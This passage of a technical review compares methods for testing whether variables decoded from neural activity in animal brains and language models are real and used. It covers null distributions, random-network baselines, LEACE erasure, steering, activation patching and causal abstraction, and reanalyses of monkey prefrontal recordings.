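The mice also seem to have used a different prior from the ideal one. A weighted average of their own recent choices, with a decay constant of about five trials, fitted their behaviour best. The researchers decoded this variable with a higher uncorrected R² than the ideal prior, but they could not test its significance because producing pseudosessions for it would require an exact model of how the mouse chooses. They instead tested the ideal prior, which correlates with the one the mice probably used. They acknowledge that others might call the signal motor preparation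 in motor areas or attention in visual areas.

### Choosing a null distribution

*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) compared several methods on simulated drifting signals, and pseudosessions performed best. But they work only for variables that the experimenter generates at random (*Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, The Transmitter). The randomization must also allow enough different sessions. If context switches once per session, always on the same trial, the only other possible session has the contexts in reverse order. Swapping the two labels does not change a probe's accuracy, so pseudosessions provide no test in such an experiment.

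Other variables need other methods. In many experiments, the next stimulus depends partly on what the animal has just done. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes exact tests for this case. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, from the same project as the study of the prior, uses pseudosessions for stimulus side but different null distributions for choice and reward, and for continuous behaviour such as wheel speed.

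When the animal itself produces the variable, researchers can build a null distribution by pairing neural activity from one session with behaviour from another. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* uses 1,000 random pairings of this kind, after cutting all sessions to the same length. The method doesn't assume that trials or neurons are independent, but it needs several sessions. Four sessions can be paired in only 24 ways, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.04.

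*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* uses a method intermediate between the two. Its pseudosessions are stretches of consecutive trials, cut at random from the joined behavioural records of all sessions. They preserve the natural pace of the behaviour without requiring a model of it.

### Coding axes that seem stable

Other properties of neural activity besides drift can make an ordinary result look impressive. Kimmel and colleagues tested whether the coding axes for offer size, choice and expected reward stayed the same during a trial by fitting a separate axis to each time bin and measuring the angles between them. Small angles suggest a stable code, but how small they must be depends on the activity.

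If all 68 units recorded from one of the monkeys varied independently, two random directions in their activity space would be about 84 degrees apart on average, ignoring sign. The average would be 57 degrees if the activity occupied only three dimensions, and 45 degrees if it occupied two. An angle of 50 degrees would therefore be remarkable only in the first case. Slowly changing firing rates also make smaller angles more likely, because each neuron's contribution to an axis cannot then change much within a few hundred milliseconds.

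Ordinary shuffling across time points or conditions destroys either the correlations between neurons or the correlations over time. Kimmel and colleagues instead generated synthetic firing rates that preserved both but contained no task variables. They counted an axis as stable only if it changed less than the axes in the synthetic data.

By this standard, the axis for offer size was stable for about half a second while the offer was visible. A different, weaker axis then carried the same information for about three seconds. The axis for choice was stable from about 1.5 seconds after the offer until the end of the trial. The result for expected reward was clear in one monkey and doubtful in the other, although judging by the angles alone, the axis would have seemed stable for long periods in both.

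The researchers used a similar null for the strength of a code, comparing each axis with 10,000 random directions drawn more often from the parts of activity space that the neurons occupied. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space would mostly have contained little activity, so almost any real axis would have seemed unusually strong by comparison.

### What untrained networks can show

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis had not corrected for the number of locations in the brain it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many of its methods return plausible results for networks with random weights. Probes recover information from these networks,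 sparse autoencoders (networks that break hidden states down into separate features) find features in them that look meaningful, and even causal methods can produce explanations of them.

The paper's opening example uses a randomly initialised BERT and 300 film reviews. Some components of the hidden states correlate with whether the review is positive, and a simple probe predicts this better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon, but the probe would still succeed. Random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so words such as "wonderful" and "boring" still produce different hidden states.

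The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on many random networks with the same architecture. If B is the number of random networks,

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just under 0.05. The paper also recommends that researchers state exactly what they want to explain, report uncertainty, and check whether other explanations fit equally well.

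In three experiments, the paper compares a trained network with 100 random ones. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks in this experiment kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent the model's input), and only the layers above them were random. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did better than this baseline, and clearly better near the output.

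Comparing a trained network with random ones measures what training adds to what the architecture and the input already provide. A layer that does no better than its random counterparts may still contain the variable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the word embeddings. A non-significant result also does not prove that training added nothing. In the sentiment experiment, the advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

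The result also depends on which parts of the network are randomized. A fully random network shows how much a probe can decode from the architecture and the text alone. Keeping the trained embeddings adds what the model has learned about individual words, so it is a stricter baseline for claims about later layers. The paper also lists a random rotation of the hidden states, but this is useless as a baseline for an ordinary ridge probe. Rotating the probe's weights in the same way restores every prediction and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the score stays exactly the same. A random rotation can only test claims about individual units.

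Beating a random network does not show which variable the trained network has learned. If the study of document relevance had included this baseline, a trained model could have beaten its random copies by a wide margin just by measuring word overlap. Detecting shared words requires comparing the query with the passage, and random layers are unlikely to make the result of that comparison linearly accessible. A word-overlap score such as BM25 would be a better baseline for ruling out that explanation for the margin. Control tasks instead measure how much the probe can learn by itself.

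Researchers can't compare a brain with a randomly initialized copy, as they can with a neural network. The closest controls are recordings of neurons from an unrelated experiment, like the motor and auditory neurons that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used, or recordings from the same area before the animal has learned the task.

The table matches each threat to a control and gives the main limit of that control.

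| Threat | Control | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift, with a variable that the experimenter randomises | Pseudosessions | Needs enough random switches |
| Slow drift, with a variable that depends on the animal | Conditional randomisation or pairing with other sessions | Pairing loses power if sessions are similar |
| Correlation with choice or reward | Vary them independently; test sums and differences | Excludes only the alternatives tested |
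| Correlation with movement or arousal | Decode the residual after subtracting what video or pupil size predicts | Misses what the measurements miss |
| Topic or word overlap in text | Compare passages on the same topic; add a word-overlap baseline | Other textual cues may remain |
| Few dimensions or smooth activity | Synthetic data with the same correlations between neurons and over time | Tests only the properties it preserves |
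| Information inherited from the input | Random networks with the same architecture; a probe on the raw input | Does not identify what training added |
| Many regions, layers or neurons tested | Correction for multiple comparisons | Does not remove any of the biases above |

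## Testing whether a decoded variable is used

A system might not use relevance even when a probe for it beats every baseline for drift, word overlap and untrained networks. To test whether the system uses relevance, researchers change its activity and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

### Erasing the variable

If a language model uses relevance to judge passages, removing relevance from its hidden states should make its judgements worse. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this idea. The researcher fits a linear probe, removes the probe's direction from the hidden state, and lets the model continue from the altered state. If ŵ is a vector of length one in the probe's direction, the removal is

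h′ = h − (ŵ·h) ŵ

Removing one direction often leaves part of the variable in the activity. Take the earlier example of two units, h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, where s is relevance and n now stands for everything else in the activity. The best probe has weights (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves s/2 + n in both units, so a new probe can still detect relevance. Amnesic probing therefore repeats the probing and removal until new probes fail. In this example, however, a second round removes the direction (1, 1), which leaves no activity at all. If the behaviour then changes, the loss of n may be the reason.

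*LEACE* (2023) solves this problem with a formula that removes everything a linear probe could use and otherwise changes the activity as little as possible. For a yes-or-no variable z, let c contain the covariance of each activation with z, and let Σ and μ be the covariance matrix and the mean of the activity. Then

h′ = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

The weights of the best linear probe are Σ⁻¹c, up to scaling, and c is the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommend for interpreting the probe. LEACE thus uses the weights to measure relevance and subtracts it along the pattern. In the example the pattern is (1, 0), so both units end up equal to n. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a simple form of steering that removes one direction is equivalent to LEACE if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

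LEACE removes all covariance between the activity and the variable, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that an MLP may still recover the variable. If a label is the product of context and a stimulus feature, as in the earlier example, its covariance with each unit is already zero. LEACE would then change nothing, and an MLP could still decode the label perfectly.

If erasing the relevance directions harms the model's judgements more than erasing random directions does, the model probably depends on something in the erased activity. It may not depend on relevance itself, because other variables can share those directions. The random directions should contain about as much activity as the relevance directions, as in Kimmel and colleagues' comparison.

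If the judgements stay the same after the erasure, the model may not use relevance, or it may use a nonlinear form that was not erased or a backup. In a transformer, the query and the passage remain available at other tokens, so if a researcher erases relevance at the last token in one layer, attention in the next layer can restore it. Erasing it at all tokens and in all later layers makes this less likely but disrupts more unrelated computation.

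### Adding a vector along a coding axis

Steering moves the activity instead of removing part of it:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is a coding axis, and α sets the size and sign of the shift along it. Researchers can take v from the probe's weights or from the difference between the average activity for relevant and irrelevant passages. The difference in averages is usually the better choice, because it describes how the activity changes with relevance.

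If a push towards "relevant" makes the model accept more passages and the opposite push makes it accept fewer, the direction can influence the judgement, but the model may not normally use it. A large push can take the activity into a range that no real input produces. It can also make the model answer "yes" to everything, so the researcher should try the same push on unrelated yes-or-no questions.

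If steering has no effect, the layer, direction or steering strength may be wrong, or the intervention may come after the model has computed its decision. As a positive control, the same code should be able to steer the model along another direction that is known to work.

### Stimulating neurons

In a brain, the closest equivalent to steering is to stimulate neurons with electricity or light. The researcher records the population, fits a coding axis, and selects neurons whose firing would shift the population's activity along that axis. During the task, the researcher stimulates these neurons on some trials and compares the animal's behaviour on those trials with its behaviour on the others.

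In a trained recurrent network, a researcher can push the activity exactly along a decoder's axis, but stimulation is much less precise. Suppose that 100 neurons contribute equally to the axis for context, half of them by firing more when colour is relevant and half by firing more when motion is relevant. An electrode excites ten neighbouring neurons, six of the first kind and four of the second. The cosine between the resulting change and the axis is

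(6 − 4) / (√10 · √100) ≈ 0.06

The square of the cosine, 0.4%, is the share of the change that lies along the axis. Using light to select ten neurons of the same kind raises the cosine to 0.32 and the share to 10%.

The rest of the change can also affect behaviour. It may spread to other areas, and the animal may notice the stimulation and learn to treat it as a cue. A specific effect is therefore more convincing than a general one. In the dots experiment, a push towards the colour context should make the monkey follow colour more and motion less, whichever side the correct target is on. A general preference for the left target would suggest that the stimulation had affected the eye movement instead.

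A negative result may mean that the stimulation reached too few neurons, or that another area also represents the context and compensates. Recording during stimulation, as Vinograd and colleagues did in the hypothalamus, at least shows whether the activity changed as intended.

### Medical errors that steering did not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether a decodable error is also correctable. Llama-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice medical questions after writing out its reasoning. Liu divided its wrong answers into missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and "overthinking", where the model gets a question right in at least six of ten attempts but wrong in this one.

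Probe weights and differences between average hidden states classified the errors equally well, with accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5% where chance is 33.3%. Yet the two kinds of axis pointed in clearly different directions, with cosines between 0.23 and 0.54. This is expected when activations are correlated, because weights and patterns then differ. Researchers therefore cannot use accuracy to choose which axis to steer along.

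Liu tried 29 ways of steering, including both kinds of axis, several layers at once and combinations of up to five directions. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. In the main test, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). The steering was strong enough to affect the model, changing 38 to 56% of the answers in three set-ups that Liu examined in detail. Steering the model towards refusing requests also worked, so the code was not at fault.

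Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas erasing ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu suggests that the model needs this direction, or others that overlap with it, to answer correctly. The evidence is limited, since a comparison by rank with only ten random directions cannot give a p-value below 1/11. The abstract calls the method LEACE, but Liu removed the difference between the averages. A version that accounted for correlations between activations lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

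The signal was also weak. A probe distinguished overthinking from the other errors with 71.6% accuracy, but always choosing the more common class would give 66.7%. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe did little better than chance (54.4% against 50%). The signal therefore arises mostly while the model is reasoning. It may be a consequence of reasoning that has gone wrong, in which case it could predict an error even if changing it would not correct the error.

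A small neural network trained to edit the hidden states did better. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.025). After so many attempts, this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that a useful edit may have to depend on the question.

### Function vectors and the answers that readouts missed

Steering can also work where readouts fail. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which can make a language model perform a task when added to its hidden state for a new question. Each vector is the average hidden state at the last token over prompts that contain examples of the task, such as countries with their capitals, minus the average over prompts without examples.

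Nadaf tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks, for 72 combinations. The standard readout was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the hidden state of an earlier layer. An answer counted as readable if its first token was among the ten most likely.

In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering worked but the lens found fewer than 10% of the answers at any layer. The reverse happened in three. In the clearest case, the base Llama-3.1-8B model named the right capital 88% of the time with a vector added at layer 4, while the lens never found more than 5.6% of the capitals. In a separate check with 14 such cases, correcting the lens for differences between layers closed the gap in only one.

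Nadaf then fitted MLP probes and ran a control task with shuffled labels. The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the probe scored 91%, the control 35% and the lens 8%. The model had therefore computed the letter but held it in a form that its output layer could not decode.

Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder. Three of them concern the colours of objects, and the test could hardly have detected a readable answer there. Ten guesses cover most of the common colours, so the probes scored at least 82% on the real labels and even higher on the shuffled ones. The other two cases are good candidates for steering without any readable answer.

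The readouts used activity from before steering, which also makes the result less paradoxical. The vector may cause the model to compute an answer that was not there before. Nadaf similarly concludes that function vectors encode instructions rather than answers.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. Steering counted as successful if the right capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens was scored only on the next one. Even after steering, the lens recovered at most 7.8% of the capitals at any layer of the base Llama model. That includes the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the model may often have written something else before the capital.

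### Swapping activity between two inputs

Swapping, also called activation patching, avoids the need to choose a direction or the size of a push. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, used it to trace relevance judgements:

1. Give the model a query with a relevant passage, ask whether the passage answers the query, and store the activity.

2. Replace the passage with an irrelevant one and run the model again.

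3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activity of one component with its stored activity from the first.

4. Measure how far the answer moves back towards "yes".

Let D be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The effect of the component is

effect = (D_swapped − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant)

An effect of 1 means the swap fully restores the original answer, and an effect of 0 means it changes nothing. A large effect shows that the component carries some difference between the two inputs that affects the answer. That difference may not be relevance, because the passages differ in almost every word. A small effect may mean that another component carries the same information, in which case the researcher would have to swap both.

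Liu and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 queries from the web-search collection MS MARCO. They chose the irrelevant passages from the top 100 results of BM25, so that word overlap alone would not easily distinguish them from relevant ones. Swaps had the largest effect at the passage and query tokens in early layers, and at the instruction tokens in middle layers. From about layer 15 of 32, the effects at all these positions approached zero, while the effect at the last token grew. The pattern was similar for a prompt that asked which of two passages was more relevant, for a second data set, and for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

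This helps to explain why Bernardelle and colleagues could decode little from the early layers at the last token. Until the middle of the network, the information that determines the answer seems to be mostly at other tokens. The large effects in the earliest layers are weaker evidence about relevance, because swapping the activity of all the passage's tokens there is nearly the same as replacing one passage's words with the other's.

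The researchers also swapped individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Only a few of the 1,024 heads had much effect at the last token, and the largest effects came from head 4 in layer 15 and head 1 in layer 31. The head in layer 31 directly makes the token "yes" or "no" more likely. Three others, in layers 8 and 10, seem to compare the query with the passage, but each had an effect of only about 0.1.

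To test whether the model needs such heads, Liu and colleagues knocked them out by replacing their output with its average. F1 combines precision and recall, and random answers would score 0.5 here. NDCG@10 measures the quality of the top ten results in a ranking. The one-passage and two-passage columns correspond to the two kinds of prompt.

| Heads removed | Judging, one passage (F1) | Judging, two passages (F1) | Ranking, one passage (NDCG@10) | Ranking, two passages (NDCG@10) |
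|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Top 20 at the passage | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at the query | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 at the instructions | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| All four groups | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Knocking out all four groups, which make up less than a tenth of the model's heads, left it judging passages no better than chance. Its rankings were about as good as the BM25 ranking it started from, which scored 0.51. The model clearly needs some of these heads for both judging and ranking. But knocking out the heads at the last token did the most damage, and some of those may be necessary for answering any yes-or-no question. Knocking them out while the model answers questions unrelated to relevance would show how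 specific they are to relevance.

Removing the heads at the passage did almost no harm, which Liu and colleagues attribute to backup copies of the information elsewhere. The knockouts also left the MLP layers intact, and these had the largest effects at the passage's tokens, which is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the heads they found are sufficient for judging relevance.

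### Two states with similar contents and different roles

Erasing and swapping can also lead to different conclusions about the same network. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. The network updates the low-level state several times for each update of the high-level state, and it produces its answer from the high-level state.

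Linear probes decoded much the same information from the network's high-level and low-level states. In Sudoku, they detected whether a cell broke the rule for its row with 88.3% accuracy from the high-level state and 88.2% from the low-level state. In mazes, they detected whether the network had found a valid path with 95.7% accuracy from the high-level state and 92.1% from the low-level state.

On Sudoku puzzles, freezing the high-level state after the first step lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing the low-level state had almost no effect. Replacing the high-level state with one from another puzzle moved the answer towards that puzzle's solution. The network therefore seems to build up its solution in the high-level state.

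In mazes, whether the high-level or low-level state matters more depends on the intervention. Setting the high-level state to zero at every step reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 points, compared with 8.5 points for the low-level state. But when Rodrigues and Kang swapped in a state from another maze, the low-level state mattered more. From the fourth step on, swapping it reduced the share by 43 to 56 points, while swapping the high-level state had little effect until the final step.

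A likely reason is that the network can rebuild a missing low-level state from the high-level state and the maze, which it receives again at each update. A state swapped in from another maze contains a wrong path that competes with the right one. Removal therefore tests whether the network needs a state, while swapping tests whether the state's contents can change the answer. Removing the high-level state at the end provides little information, because the output is computed directly from it.

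Rodrigues and Kang also removed individual probe directions, which did no more harm than removing random ones. They conclude that these directions have no special causal importance. The network could still use the variables, because a variable can remain decodable after a single direction is removed, as the two-unit example shows. Repeating the analysis with LEACE would be a stronger test.

### The nonlinear representation dilemma

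Researchers can also swap a single variable instead of a whole component, if they have a reversible map φ that separates it from the rest of the activity. They first propose an algorithm, such as "check whether the passage answers the query, then say yes or no". They then use φ to turn the hidden state into latent variables, replace one with its value from another input, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should match what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the two outputs match.

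The usual method learns φ from examples but allows only rotations of the activity space. Since networks may encode variables nonlinearly, it seems natural to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes meaningless without any restriction. A perfect map then exists between any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets five conditions:

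- It is possible to number all the inputs, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activity, in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table and perform all of the algorithm's computation itself. Each input produces its own pattern of activity, so the map can identify the input from that pattern. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can then output a pattern that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires.

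The experiments show that flexible maps can do this even for networks that fail the last condition. In one task, a network received four vectors and had to report whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer held the two comparisons separately. Nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer, and more than 80% even for networks with random weights.

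In another task, language models completed sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had a single variable, the order in which the names appeared. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task.

In practice, even the nonlinear maps stayed at about 50% accuracy for one equality-task algorithm, which first copies the input's first vector. In the language task, the maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

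Sutter and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this problem. A researcher with good reason to expect a linear code can allow only linear maps. Otherwise, the researcher must weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. The largest language model they tested began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, but simpler maps succeeded only later, and linear maps approached that accuracy only by the end. Plotting accuracy for maps of different complexity can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one. But there is no agreed rule for how much complexity is too much, and Sutter and colleagues note that the older dispute over powerful probes never settled this either.

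Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that even an unrestricted map gives real control over the network, and so shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. They add that a good explanation should also predict what the network does in new cases, which a lookup table cannot do. To check this for a relevance variable, a researcher could fit the map on one set of topics and test the swaps on others.

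They also hold that a representation must be able to be wrong, so when a model accepts an irrelevant passage, its internal relevance variable should have the value "relevant". A researcher can check this by running a probe on the passages the model misjudges.

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the lookup table, but swaps can still mislead. A follow-up paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), showed that a linear map can join two directions that are unrelated in the network. Suppose that a is +1 for a sentence about a woman and −1 for one about a man, while b determines the next verb, "are" if positive and "is" if negative. In the network, a has no influence on b. b is −1 for both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter".

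We can define the latent variables as u = a and v = b − a, so that b = u + v. The sentence about the man has u = −1 and v = 0. If we replace its u with the value from the sentence about the woman, u = 1, then b becomes 1 + 0 = 1 and the model continues with "are". The swap makes it look as if the model chose the verb's number by the subject's gender. The researchers found a map of this kind in Pythia-1b, a real language model.

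Their other example is more worrying, because the algorithm was plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute a variable for carrying the one. Replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear map made such swaps succeed on held-out sums of the same kind, so that test did not expose the problem. But the direction that distinguished the sums was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas in a genuine case of verb agreement the two could align.

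The swaps had shown that the two dimensions used by the map could change the answer, but not that the model needed them. When Sutter and colleagues erased both dimensions, the model still solved 98.8% of the sums, compared with 99.1% before. They acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated.

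## Three analyses of the same recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex

The recordings that Mante and colleagues made while monkeys judged coloured, moving dots are public, and other researchers have since reanalysed them with different methods. Their conclusions differ on how the brain handles the irrelevant feature. When a monkey judges colour, the motion of the dots has little effect on its choice. The brain could suppress the motion information before or after it reaches the prefrontal cortex, or leave it intact and keep it out of the decision in some other way.

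Two monkeys, A and F, completed more than 280,000 trials between them. The dots appeared for 750 milliseconds on each trial. Colour and motion each pointed to one of two targets, at one of three strengths, so there were 36 stimuli and, counting both contexts, 72 conditions. The researchers recorded from the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements, and from the area around it.

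### Targeted dimensionality reduction

Most neurons responded to several task variables at once, such as colour, context and the coming choice. To separate these signals, Mante and colleagues used targeted dimensionality reduction, which finds one coding axis for each variable in the activity of the whole population:

1. For each neuron and each moment in the trial, regress the firing rate r on the task variables across trials k:

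   r(k) = β₁ choice(k) + β₂ motion(k) + β₃ colour(k) + β₄ context(k) + β₅

2. Collect the motion coefficients β₂ of all neurons into a vector. It describes how the population's activity changes with motion when choice, colour and context stay the same. Do the same for the other three variables.

3. Remove noise. Find the 12 principal components that account for most of the variance in the average responses, and keep only the part of each vector that lies in the space they span.

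4. Pick one moment for each variable, so that each has a single fixed vector.

5. Make the vectors orthogonal. Leave the choice vector as it is, subtract from the motion vector whatever part of it points along the choice vector, and continue in the same way with colour and context.

6. Project the average activity in each condition onto the four resulting axes.

Because the regression predicts activity from the task variables, its vectors are closer to activation patterns than to probe weights. The order in step 5 also matters, because any part of the motion signal that points along the choice axis counts as choice.

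While the monkey watched the dots, the activity moved steadily along the choice axis. Motion and colour also shifted it along their own axes, in proportion to their strength, and these shifts were almost as large when the feature was irrelevant. Strong irrelevant motion moved the activity further along the motion axis than medium relevant motion did, although it had almost no effect on the monkey's choices. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used a different method to find the axes and also found both relevant and irrelevant features in the population's activity.

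These results are hard to reconcile with suppression before the prefrontal cortex. The axes also pointed in nearly the same directions in both contexts, which seemed to exclude two other explanations, in which context turns either the sensory axes or the choice axis so that only the relevant feature pushes the activity towards a choice. For colour, however, the evidence against early suppression comes from only one animal, because in monkey F the pattern for colour resembled the pattern for choice so closely that Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early suppression.

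### How an input can arrive without affecting the choice

To find a mechanism that could explain the results, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received motion and colour equally strongly in both contexts, along with an input indicating the context. It learned to accumulate evidence along a line attractor, and context determined which feature moved its activity along the line.

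A simplified example shows how this can work. Let e be the position along the choice axis, and let m and c be the activity along the motion and colour axes. In the motion context, suppose that

de/dt = m, dm/dt = −m, dc/dt = −c

A pulse of motion that sets m to 1 dies away, adding 1 to e as it does. A pulse of colour also dies away but leaves e unchanged. In the colour context, the first equation becomes de/dt = c, so a colour pulse changes e and a motion pulse does not. A motion pulse moves the activity equally far along the motion axis in both contexts, so a researcher who looked only at that axis would see no suppression.

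In general, the lasting effect of a small pulse is s·i, where i is the pulse and s is what Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. With the coordinates in the order (e, m, c), s is (1, 1, 0) in the motion context and (1, 0, 1) in the colour context. s is the left eigenvector of the dynamics with eigenvalue zero, and the line attractor runs along the corresponding right eigenvector. In the trained network, the selection vector was always orthogonal to the irrelevant input.

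The network reproduced most features of the recordings, but its sensory signals lasted as long as the dots were on the screen, while the monkeys' signals faded earlier. More importantly, Mante and colleagues trained the network to do the task without fitting it to the neurons. The resemblance shows that selection by recurrent dynamics is possible, but other mechanisms might match the recordings equally well.

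### Two explanations that fit equally well

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear state-space models directly to the same recordings (727 neurons from monkey A and 574 from monkey F). They had no recordings from the areas that supply the inputs u(t), so they had to estimate u(t) from the neural activity, along with the dynamics A and the input weights B. They fitted models in which A, B, both or neither could differ between contexts. To compare the models, they left out one of the 36 stimuli at a time and tested how well each model predicted the average responses to it. The last column of the table gives the models' predictions for an experiment that briefly pushes the activity away from its normal path.

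| Dynamics (A) | Input weights (B) | Fit to left-out stimuli | Predicted effect of a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both contexts | Same in both contexts | Much worse | – |
| Differ | Same in both contexts | Good | Often grows before it fades |
| Same in both contexts | Differ | About as good | Fades |
| Differ | Differ | About as good | Grows less before it fades |

The dynamics or the inputs must therefore change with context, but the recordings are not enough to tell which. The fits explained less than half of the variance in the unsmoothed averages, about 27% in monkey A. A more flexible method that does not require linear dynamics did hardly any better, so the restriction to linear models is not the main reason for the unexplained variance.

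The model with changing inputs is surprising, given that Mante and colleagues had found stable sensory axes. A variation on the earlier example shows how both can be true. Keep the dynamics fixed, and let e accumulate the activity g along a further direction:

de/dt = g, dg/dt = −g

Suppose that a motion pulse always sets m to 1, and also sets g to 0.5 when motion is relevant. The pulse then adds 0.5 to e in the motion context and nothing in the colour context. Yet the irrelevant input is only 11% weaker than the relevant one and differs in direction by 27 degrees, and the two responses are identical along the motion axis.

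The changes in Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' fitted model were similarly modest. In monkey A, irrelevant motion was on average 38% weaker than relevant motion, and irrelevant colour was 22% weaker. The main input directions turned by 33 and 25 degrees. The model's activity, projected onto Mante and colleagues' axes, looked much like the real recordings, so the original plots cannot rule out inputs that depend on context.

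The reason why the data could not decide is that the activity changes from one moment to the next by

x(t) − x(t−1) = (A − I) x(t−1) + B u(t)

where x is the latent state and I is the identity matrix. The recordings reveal only the sum on the right. If nobody has measured the inputs, a change in one term can compensate for a change in the other. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues penalised large inputs and limited each feature to a few input dimensions, which rules out models that explain everything by complicated inputs. Those restrictions were not enough to settle the question.

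They demonstrated the problem on a trained network similar to Mante and colleagues', in which they knew the inputs were the same in both contexts. The model with context-dependent inputs fitted this network's activity just as well as the correct model did. But it needed an unusually large number of latent dimensions and extreme amplification of some signals, which could have served as a warning. Neither model needed these to fit the monkey data.

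Recording many neurons at once might help, because the recurrent dynamics also shape the trial-to-trial fluctuations that neurons share, which are lost when averages from separate sessions are combined. Mante and colleagues mention one piece of direct evidence about the inputs. In monkey A, they recorded from area MT, which processes visual motion, and found no consistent change in firing rates with context. But they do not show these data, and motion signals could also reach the prefrontal cortex by other routes.

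Perturbing the activity would be a more decisive test. In the model with changing dynamics, perturbations along several of the main directions of population activity grew before they decayed, while in the model with changing inputs they decayed without growing first. The difference was much clearer in the size of the whole population's response than along the choice axis, so an experimenter would need to record many neurons during the perturbation.

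### Why four task variables need up to 18 dimensions

The task has only four variables (motion, colour, context and choice), but the best linear models needed between 13 and 18 latent dimensions. Part of the difference comes from signals that Mante and colleagues' four axes leave out. These include activity that changed over the course of a trial in the same way in every condition, and activity that reflected the strength of the motion or colour regardless of which target it favoured.

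The choice signal also had more than one dimension. It first appeared along directions in which activity rotated and faded fairly quickly, then moved to others in which it persisted. Aoi and colleagues had also found two phases, but in their analysis evidence first accumulated along a straight line and the rotation came later. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' early and late choice axes were close to two of Aoi and colleagues' axes, so the two groups disagree mainly about the dynamics that produce the signals.

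The extra dimensions do not seem to result from the models being linear. The more flexible method needed a similar number of dimensions, and a linear fit to the trained network showed neither the two phases nor the multidimensional inputs found in the monkeys. A single line attractor with one input for each feature is therefore too simple to describe these recordings.

### A small circuit that suppresses the irrelevant feature

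Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion about the irrelevant feature. They assumed that a small circuit produces the task-related part of the activity:

y = Qx
dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)
z = w_out x

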